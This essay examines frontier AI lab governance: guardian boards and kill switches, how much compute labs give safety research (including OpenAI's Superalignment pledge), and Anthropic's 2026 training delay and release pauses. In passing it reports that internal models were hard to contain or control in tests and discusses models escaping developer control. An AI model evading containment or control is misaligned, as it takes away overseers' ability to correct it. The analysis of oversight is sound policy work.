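Guardians can coexist with investors for generations when both want the company to make money. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey and appoints all its directors. The trustees must provide income for a school, so they would breach their duty by choosing directors who sacrificed profit for other causes. A foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, and spends its share of the profits mainly on research and charity. Fried and Reiter argue that these successes should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because OpenAI's mission may require it to give up profitable projects. Other companies with public missions, such as Patagonia and Mozilla, avoid the conflict by having no outside investors, but a frontier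 lab can hardly do without them.

OpenAI's Foundation has a stake worth roughly $275 billion and has mostly been hiring people to make grants. If it comes to see its job as funding good causes from OpenAI's profits, OpenAI might become stable, because the Foundation would resemble the Hershey trust and have few arguments with investors. But the Foundation would also have stopped guarding against the company's own products. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research on foundation-owned companies, which suggests that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps to prevent this, but OpenAI's overlapping boards provide little separation.

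### The case for a kill switch

Fried and Reiter recommend a kill switch like Anthropic's. They expect the threat of removal to work without anyone carrying it out, because guardians who want to keep their positions would avoid extreme decisions. Fried told Gioino that they "can't go too far". He and Reiter also think investors would hesitate to remove guardians who were acting against a genuine danger to humanity, because many investors would share the concern and the rest would fear public anger or government intervention.

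If nearly all the investors recognize a danger, however, an ordinary board would probably act on it too. Guardians matter most when they see a danger that investors doubt and a great deal of money depends on ignoring it. In that situation, the kill switch prevents a costly error if the guardians are mistaken, but removes the company's last internal protection if they are right. Nobody can tell in advance which case will be more common. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little.

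A waiting period could reduce this problem. If a vote to remove the guardians took effect six months later, shareholders could not use it just to get a particular model released, but they could still remove guardians who had become permanently unreasonable.

Who can use the switch also matters. Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic's October prospectus and assumed that the switch protected investors. If the founders and employees can now end the trust together, as Mowshowitz concludes, the switch mainly protects management and gives them a legal power that their counterparts at OpenAI lacked when they defeated its board.

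The evidence for the whole argument is thin. The three arrangements have operated for about 35 years combined, 25 of those at Ben & Jerry's, and have produced two public crises. Ordinary boards also have destructive fights, and Fried and Reiter do not compare the rates. Anthropic has avoided a crisis so far, but Fried and Reiter admit they don't know whether the kill switch is the reason.

The 2023 crisis at OpenAI is also a doubtful example of double trouble. It threatened investors with ruin, but three months later the company was valued at nearly three times its price of the year before. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI became less safe. The directors most willing to challenge Altman lost their seats, and several safety-minded researchers later left, which supports Fried and Reiter's view. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI years earlier without a boardroom crisis, so some of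 the researchers might have gone anyway. The outcome should be compared with what would have happened if the board had done nothing, which could have been worse if its doubts about Altman were justified.

Poor preparation may explain the failure better than too much power does. The board gave its largest partner a few minutes' notice, offered the staff no examples and chose an interim chief executive who turned against it within three days. The board may have had to act secretly at first because, as its defenders can argue, Altman would have rallied his supporters if he had known. But it should have ended the secrecy once he was out, and the directors could have explained why they no longer trusted him.

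### A practical test for guardians

To judge whether a lab's guardians could win a serious dispute, people need to consider what would happen in the week after the guardians used their power, not only what the charter says.

Guardians need information that doesn't come through the chief executive. OpenAI's directors could not have asked for a safety review of ChatGPT's release if they learned of the release from Twitter. Researchers should be able to send test results and incident reports straight to the guardians, and the guardians should be able to question them without management present. One way to check is to find out how the guardians heard about the company's last serious safety incident, because hearing about it from the press would suggest that their oversight is weak.

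Mission guardians also need their own staff and lawyers, and a budget that the company can't cut. Staff can investigate a problem while it is still small, and lawyers can prepare a public explanation that is specific without being defamatory. In their first lawsuit, the Ben & Jerry's directors alleged that Unilever had refused to pay them. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic's trust receives a modest sum from the company for its expenses, so the trustees would be safer if a few years of funding were already in a separate account. The OpenAI Foundation has plenty of money, but there is little sign that it has a safety staff.

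Before dismissing a chief executive, guardians should know who will take over and be confident the successor will stand by the decision. OpenAI had two interim chief executives in three days. Approaching a candidate during a dispute risks a leak, but a board that discusses succession every year can approach one without arousing suspicion. At Anthropic the most obvious successors are the other founders, who might refuse to replace a colleague they had worked with for years. The trust's directors would therefore need at least one credible candidate outside that group.

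The lab's compute has to keep running during the dispute. Its contracts should require suppliers to continue service after a change of leadership, and no single supplier should be able to shut down most of the lab's work. OpenAI and Anthropic each now buy from several companies, so both are better protected than OpenAI was in 2023. Several suppliers could still want the same outcome, particularly if the guardians planned to cancel orders for chips. A supplier that also builds its own models can offer the lab's staff jobs, as Microsoft did, even if it doesn't interrupt service.

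Enough employees must be willing to stay, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. Guardians who meet researchers regularly are less likely to seem like strangers in a crisis. They could also promise that if a safety dispute drove investors away, the company would still go ahead with any planned share sale or buy back some equity itself. Employees could be asked in an anonymous yearly survey whether they would stay if the guardians overruled management on a safety question. If most key researchers say they would leave, the guardians should try a smaller step, such as delaying one release and publishing their reasons, before they risk dismissing the chief executive.

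## Dividing computing power inside the lab

A lab's managers decide every few months how much compute each team gets. The OpenAI Foundation's published list of decisions that need its approval does not include this one, and Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management. A safety team therefore has to compete for chips with colleagues who want them for other work.

### Four uses for the same chips

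A lab uses its compute in four main ways. Capability researchers run experiments to learn how to build better models. A final training run produces the model the lab releases, and inference is running that model for customers. Safety researchers also need compute, for example to test whether people can oversee a model more capable than they are. Published figures rarely separate all four uses, and most combine everything except inference as research and development (R&D).

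Epoch AI estimates that R&D took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. In 2025, the company divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The table also includes Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic and for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
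| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion (projected) | Roughly equal | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese figures come from the companies' stock market filings and are fairly reliable. The others come from press reports of internal documents, some of which included forecasts. The pattern still makes sense, because a lab with many customers has to use many of its chips to serve them. Rising sales therefore leave fewer chips for research unless the lab adds capacity even faster.

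Final training runs account for a small share of AI labs' spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, to generating synthetic training data and to models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

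A safety team competes for chips most directly with the people running capability experiments. Taking chips from a final training run would delay a product, and taking them from customers would lose sales at once, so managers have strong reasons to protect both. Experiments of either kind can usually wait, but a capability experiment may improve the next model, while a successful safety experiment may give the lab a reason not to sell a product.

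### Who decides

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, describes how OpenAI divided computing power among its teams in 2023 and 2024. Its leaders reassessed each team's compute budget every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers with a new project could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told teams when their requests were refused, and other executives, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Kahn's account comes from anonymous sources close to a team whose requests were often refused, and neither McGrew nor Murati commented on it.

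A quarterly budget lets a lab move computing power to promising new ideas soon after they appear. But it also means the safety team has to defend a multi-year promise of computing power every three months, against other teams that can usually point to a product that needs the chips.

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab must compete with their parent companies' other businesses for chips before dividing their own share. Epoch AI's first guess is that each lab gets about half of its parent's compute. Google's cloud customers and the systems that recommend content to users use the rest. The compute available to a safety researcher at either lab therefore depends on how the parent divides its chips and how the lab divides its share.

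### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team never got close to that, according to the half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and routinely refused it flex compute. The team published one well-known experiment, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarizes a New Yorker investigation, gives the team's share as 1–2% of OpenAI's compute.

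Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other groups. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the team's work would continue within OpenAI's broader research.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips, never returned to work after that. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, since a team already short of compute would suffer more after losing its strongest advocate. Either way, one executive's influence protected the team more than a public promise did.

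Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI's safety work had to rise with "the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones. That research strategy is defensible, but it replaced the one OpenAI had promised the compute for.

OpenAI also came to describe the promise more broadly. In written answers to US senators in the summer of 2024, it said it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety, without limiting this to Superalignment. This reading has some basis, because the 2023 announcement had said that many teams would contribute. But "AI safety" could also cover the filters that block misuse of ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have to run anyway. If such work counts, a lab can meet its target without giving its safety researchers any more computing power.

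### How 20% can become 0.2%

The promise was also much smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI's capacity has grown greatly since then.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in 2023 and tripled it every year. The growth rate is an assumption, but a realistic one: Epoch AI reports that the company had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The pledge is then worth 20 units. If a lab promises a fraction *p* of its present capacity, spreads it evenly over *n* years and grows by a factor *g* each year, the share of capacity that safety research receives in year *t* is

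*p* / (*n* × *g*^(*t* − 1)).

With *p* = 20%, *n* = 4 and *g* = 3, the share is 5% in the first year and 20% ÷ (4 × 27), or about 0.2%, in the fourth.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until a large share in the last year. The table shows all three possibilities, with the third as 1 unit a year for three years and then 17 in the fourth.

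| Year | Total capacity | 5 units every year | 20 units every year | Mostly in the last year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 100 | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 2024 | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0.3% |
| 2025 | 900 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% |

Someone who took the announcement to mean a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have expected 800 units over the four years. Under the most generous reading, the total is 80, and under the other two it is 20.

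The New Yorker's figure of 1–2% therefore can't show whether OpenAI broke its pledge. In the second year of the example, a team with 1.7% of capacity would be getting exactly its share under the even schedule. OpenAI could also argue that it still has until July 2027 to deliver. But OpenAI's growth makes the refusals harder to excuse, because keeping the pledge soon required only a small share of its computing power. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A fifth of that is about 21,000, or only 1.2% of the 1.74 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using two years later. The compute OpenAI had "secured" in 2023 may have included capacity it had ordered but not received, which would raise that percentage somewhat.

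### Writing a pledge that outsiders can check

OpenAI's wording left open almost everything an outsider would need to know. A better pledge would settle these points in advance:

| Term | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | A checkable version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | "Compute", with no measure | Chip-hours, adjusted for the power of each chip |
| Denominator | Compute secured by July 2023 | All compute the lab uses in the same quarter |
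| Period | Four years, with no schedule | A minimum for every quarter |
| Who may draw on it | Superalignment at first, later safety work in general | Named teams, for listed kinds of work |
| Who reports | Nobody | The lab, with an outside auditor checking its records |
| After a breach | Nothing | The lab repays the shortfall next quarter from capability research and publishes the reason |

A lab that sets its target for safety research as a number of chips, without adjusting for their computing power, could meet it by giving safety researchers the oldest ones. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's capacity rose about 9.5-fold in electrical power but about 17-fold in computing power.

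Measuring safety research's share against all compute prevents a similar problem. If OpenAI had promised safety research a fifth of its R&D compute, that share would have fallen from about 15% of its total compute in 2024 to 10% in 2025, just because customers needed more compute.

The fourth term is the hardest to write because much safety work also makes models more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. A lab's pledge should follow the same rule by leaving doubtful projects out of the safety total. Otherwise, managers have a strong incentive to relabel work they wanted to do anyway as safety work.

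Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a method for the reporting in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The lab would log the chip-hours of every job, who ran it, and what code and data it used. It would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had not classed as capability research. An outside auditor would verify the results. Dean and Larsen designed the method to check whether labs were slowing down, but the same log would show whether a safety team got its chips. They concede that a determined company could cheat the basic version, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That error is small enough to tell whether a lab has halved its capability research, but a lab could still end a small safety program without detection.

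### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, the company proposed that labs report how they allocate compute. Its reason, quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

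With its 6% figure, Anthropic disclosed more about safety research's share of compute than OpenAI ever did about Superalignment's, but the figure covers a single week that Anthropic chose. It is also a share of R&D compute alone, a smaller base than OpenAI used for its pledge. If R&D still takes about 60% of Anthropic's compute, as it did in 2025, safety research gets about 3.6% of the total. Many people will find that low for a company founded by safety-minded researchers.

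Even a 3.6% share is a large amount of computing power. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At 3.6%, safety research would have used about $360 million of compute that quarter, compared with the $433 million that Anthropic spent on compute for all purposes in 2023. The absolute amount determines which experiments safety researchers can run, but the share is a better guide to whether they can keep up with the colleagues who are making the models more capable. Keeping up is what matters for a lab that justifies its place at the frontier by its safety research.

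Money is even harder to trace than chips. TechSpot reports that more than half of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, but a payment to a cloud supplier doesn't show whose experiments it funded. The OpenAI Foundation's grants for AI resilience don't show how money is divided inside the company either, because they pay for work outside it.

### People and chips

The share of compute a lab gives to safety can be a poor measure of its effort, because some safety work needs people more than chips. Discovering emergent misalignment took only a little further training of existing models. At the end of 2023, a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have given each of Superalignment's 25 members more than 800 H100s. OpenAI's managers could reasonably have doubted that so few people would use that many chips well, but that doubt does not explain why they refused much smaller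 requests.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two inputs combine, in which progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labor and *C* is R&D compute. The model describes progress in AI software, and nobody knows whether safety research follows the same curve. If it does, doubling the compute alone raises progress by 37%, and doubling the staff alone raises it by 46%. A lab that doubled its safety compute but lost half its safety researchers would make about 7% less progress, while its published share of compute looked better than ever. Something like that loss did happen at OpenAI, where Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left by August, including John Schulman, a co-founder.

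A lab should therefore report the number and seniority of its safety researchers alongside their compute. It could address the worry about waste by lending the safety team's idle chips to other teams, as long as the safety team can reclaim them within days. That worry will probably also weaken as AI agents do more of the research, because a safety team without compute will then be short of labor too.

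### Where extra safety compute should come from

To give safety research more compute, a lab has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026) compares the two in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, using an economic model where a regulator tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose. Taking compute from capability research also delays each dangerous capability, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare. But it leaves the world exposed to each stage for longer and makes customers wait for better models. In the model, the regulator does best to take compute from customers alone if finishing the frontier models would improve their service enough. Otherwise, the regulator does best to take some from capability research as well.

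In Gan's main case, moving customers' compute to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These numbers depend on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured well. A more useful result is that the model gives safety research its extra compute early, when the knowledge can still reduce later risks. A pledge that lets a lab postpone most of its contribution until the fourth year conflicts with this result. Gan also finds little disadvantage in committing the compute before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless the safety work itself speeds up capabilities.

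Gan's limit includes the service customers lose but not the revenue the lab loses. Anthropic has to pay its suppliers mostly out of sales, so every chip it moves from customers to safety research makes its compute commitments harder to meet.

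## Holding back when it costs money

A lab can also reduce risk by delaying, restricting or stopping a model, although its suppliers still expect payment while it waits. The large labs have written policies on when to hold back, but each has kept some freedom to relax its policy if competitors don't follow similar ones.

### From a test result to a delay

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same steps. Each lab decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests its models for them during development. If a model has such an ability or comes close, staff assess whether the safeguards are good enough, and someone senior decides whether to go ahead. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, called misuse classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers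 it learned in training.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while OpenAI is still developing it. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to management, which decides. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release.

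As of 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, when a model reached a "critical capability level". One of Google's internal governance bodies had to approve the safety case before the model's general release.

Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since July and relies on a roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports, some of which go to external reviewers. Under version 2, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and informed the board and the trust. The policy's published 2026 change log lists a requirement to brief the trust regularly.

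In all three labs, the first decision therefore belongs to people who also answer for the company's commercial success.

The frameworks differ in how far they let a lab go when its competitors are less careful:

| Framework | When the lab may relax its rules | What it must do first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a catastrophe with AI | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
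| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the decision, and judge that it adds little danger |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | No set procedure |

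The reasoning behind these clauses is that withholding a dangerous ability protects few people if it is available elsewhere. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because a terrorist would choose the least protected model. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because each model that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger, even if rivals have been careless. The clauses also let standards fall to the level of the least careful lab, because each developer can point to another that relaxed its rules first. OpenAI's requirement to announce the change makes it harder to relax the rules unnoticed.

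### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, which set the safeguards required for models of a given ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment did not depend on what competitors were doing, apart from an emergency exception.

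The October 2024 version widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors. In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed one of its security standards to exclude theft by certain well-placed employees, eight days before it released the first model that had to meet the standard. The change may have been sensible, since few companies can stop a skilled insider, but its timing showed how easily a lab can meet a standard by rewriting it.

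Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, ended the original commitment. According to the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, a pause by one developer while others went ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it no longer made sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead. According to The Next Web, the new version commits Anthropic only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a critical essay, says that Anthropic now has to delay only if its leaders conclude both that it is ahead in the race and that the danger is material.

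Those two conditions have some logic, because only a lab that is ahead can wait without falling behind. But Anthropic itself decides whether they are met, and when several labs are within months of each other, it can nearly always find a measure by which a rival leads. The 2023 commitment required the company to stop if it failed a test it had written earlier, whereas the 2026 policy leaves the decision to its leaders at the moment when stopping would cost the most.

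The defense of the change is that Anthropic might never have kept the original promise. A lab that expects to break a commitment under pressure is better off admitting it early, and a policy that people believe in can shape daily decisions more than one they expect to abandon. Even so, the old promise gave employees and journalists a clear standard for accusing the company of breaking its word, and such an accusation is much harder to prove under the new one.

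### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise still stands, although it isn't legally binding, and its suggested trigger may already have been met. Altman expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, at least one of its closest competitors probably has an even chance of building one within two years. OpenAI could still argue that it expects to get there first, or that the competitor isn't careful enough to qualify.

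OpenAI came closest to joining forces with a competitor during its 2023 crisis, when, according to press reports, its directors approached Anthropic about a merger and Anthropic declined. Joining forces now would be far more complicated, because OpenAI would still owe its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and competition authorities would examine any agreement between two such large companies. Its compute contracts might offer the most practical way to help. A lab that stopped training could rent its chips to the project it was assisting and use the income to cover some of its own payments. OpenAI could make the promise more credible by describing such an arrangement in advance and naming someone outside management to decide when the trigger had been met.

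### What Anthropic held back in November 2026

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive announced several ways the company was holding back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented these limits as first steps toward rules he wants for the whole industry.

| Measure | What Anthropic stopped | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
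| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January at least | Smaller-scale research and development |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved | Sales of existing models |
| Internal limit | Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited use during further testing |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research for its first 14 days | Research with older models |

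Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

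This resembles the logic of the 2023 policy, because Anthropic compared its safeguards with a standard, found them inadequate and waited. But it chose the standard itself shortly before applying it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had also activated part of its scaling policy just before the listing. Amodei, however, described the delay as a step Anthropic took on its own initiative.

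The training delay probably slows the arrival of dangerous AI very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than the six-week delay because researchers can keep working in the meantime and find better methods for the eventual training run. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei as expecting to recover some of the lost time this way, "but far from all".

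The 14-day waiting period may have a larger effect, though it sounds like a smaller concession. It applies to every new frontier model, so the delays accumulate as each generation of AI helps to build the next. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The two estimates are not independent, and both depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can improve itself.

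Amodei has recommended that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

Some readers doubted that the training delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. The staff transfers are better evidence of sincerity than the delay, since Anthropic could have called a routine gap in its schedule a pause without moving anyone off model development.

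### What investors and employees heard

A month before the announcement, Anthropic had told investors something rather different in its prospectus. Mowshowitz read it as leaving it to the industry as a whole to slow down and playing down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety.

The November delay doesn't clearly contradict the prospectus, because a six-week wait is short enough to leave Anthropic close to its rivals. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Those narrow leads are also why Anthropic could accept a six-week delay but might refuse a six-month one. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it well. A year's delay would require the kind of coordination the prospectus described.

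Employees seem to want more restraint than their companies have offered. Axios reported on November 24 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

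Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would not slow the development of more powerful AI if the lab used those models for research. The lab would lose revenue, much of the danger would remain, and outsiders would know less about what it had built. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its 14-day wait addresses the problem, but only for those 14 days.

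### What a six-week delay costs

The cost of a delay depends mostly on what happens to the chips and when the new model would have gone on sale. The following example uses Anthropic's published figures where they exist, with these assumptions:

- Anthropic pays the $70.7 billion due under its compute contracts in the 12 months after September 2026 in equal weekly amounts.
- Research and development takes 60% of its compute, as in 2025.
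- The postponed run would have used 40% of that research compute during the six weeks. Final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and concentrating that in three months gives 40%.
- Anthropic can switch half of the freed chips to serving customers, and the rest go to experiments.
- Each dollar of switched compute brings in $2 of sales. Anthropic's average in the third quarter was about $4.25 ($17.0 billion of revenue on roughly $4 billion of compute for inference), but the extra demand is probably worth less.
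- The new model would have added $20 billion a year to revenue, and its launch slips by the full six weeks.

| Item | Calculation | Over six weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract payments | $70.7 billion ÷ 52 × 6 | $8.2 billion |
| Compute freed by the delay, at cost | $8.2 billion × 60% × 40% | $2.0 billion |
| Extra sales from switched chips | $2.0 billion × 50% × $2 | $2.0 billion gained |
| Revenue put off | $20 billion ÷ 52 × 6 | $2.3 billion lost |

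Anthropic would owe the payments of about $1.4 billion a week anyway, so they aren't a cost of the delay. The net loss is about $350 million, compared with $2.3 billion if none of the chips could be switched. The extra sales also come immediately, while the lost revenue comes months later, when the model would have launched.

A more pessimistic assumption is that all of Anthropic's growth stops for six weeks and then resumes. Earlier, the revenue needed to support its contracts over those 12 months came to about $129 billion. Anthropic would reach that total if its revenue rose steadily from a rate of $68 billion a year to $190 billion. If the growth starts a fraction *d* of a year late, revenue over the year falls short by

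($190 billion − $68 billion) × (*d* − *d*²/2).

For a six-week delay, *d* is 6/52 and the shortfall is about $13 billion. For a six-month delay, the shortfall is about $46 billion, leaving $83 billion in revenue. At 55% of revenue, Anthropic could put about $46 billion toward compute and would have to take another $25 billion from its reserves. Tully expected those reserves to exceed $200 billion after the share sale, so Anthropic could probably survive a six-month delay financially if its customers came back.

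Holding back a finished model costs money in a different way, because Anthropic has already paid for the training and the model loses value until it is released. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of matching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, which works out to about 26% in six weeks. Customers can still buy the lab's older models, but the new one will have less of an advantage when it is released. Release pauses are therefore likely to be harder to sustain than short training delays, even though they do less to slow progress.

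ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. With roughly 17 billion shares, this added about $250 billion to the company's value, many times the cost of the delay even in the most pessimistic case above. The announcement may not have caused the rise, since Nolan mentions weekend rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But a board can no longer assume that shareholders will object to a short delay.

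### Limits that competitors might share

A lab loses less by waiting if its competitors wait too. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call for slower progress in September. They had not agreed on what to limit or how to measure it.

OpenAI made its own proposal on the day Anthropic announced its delay. Altman and Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model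 gives the correct next words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and better predictors have lower perplexity. Perplexity is easy to calculate, and it has fallen fairly predictably as labs have used more compute.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, which can make it far better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A lab at its perplexity limit could therefore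 keep making its models more dangerous.

Kaplan's objection is good, but it also applies to Anthropic's delay, which postpones pretraining and lets smaller-scale research continue. Perplexity could still be useful as one of several measures, since it would be much harder for a lab to game limits on perplexity, task performance and research compute all at once.

Amodei has considered two broader methods: limiting the compute that labs use for AI research, and blocking models that pass certain danger thresholds until their safeguards improve. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei prefers the second because it rewards labs for developing safer technology. Lifland prefers limits on research compute. Blocking unsafe models requires judging which models are safe, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment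 is too weak to avoid contested decisions. A limit on compute requires only an accurate count of how many chips are used for each purpose, but it slows careful labs as much as careless ones.

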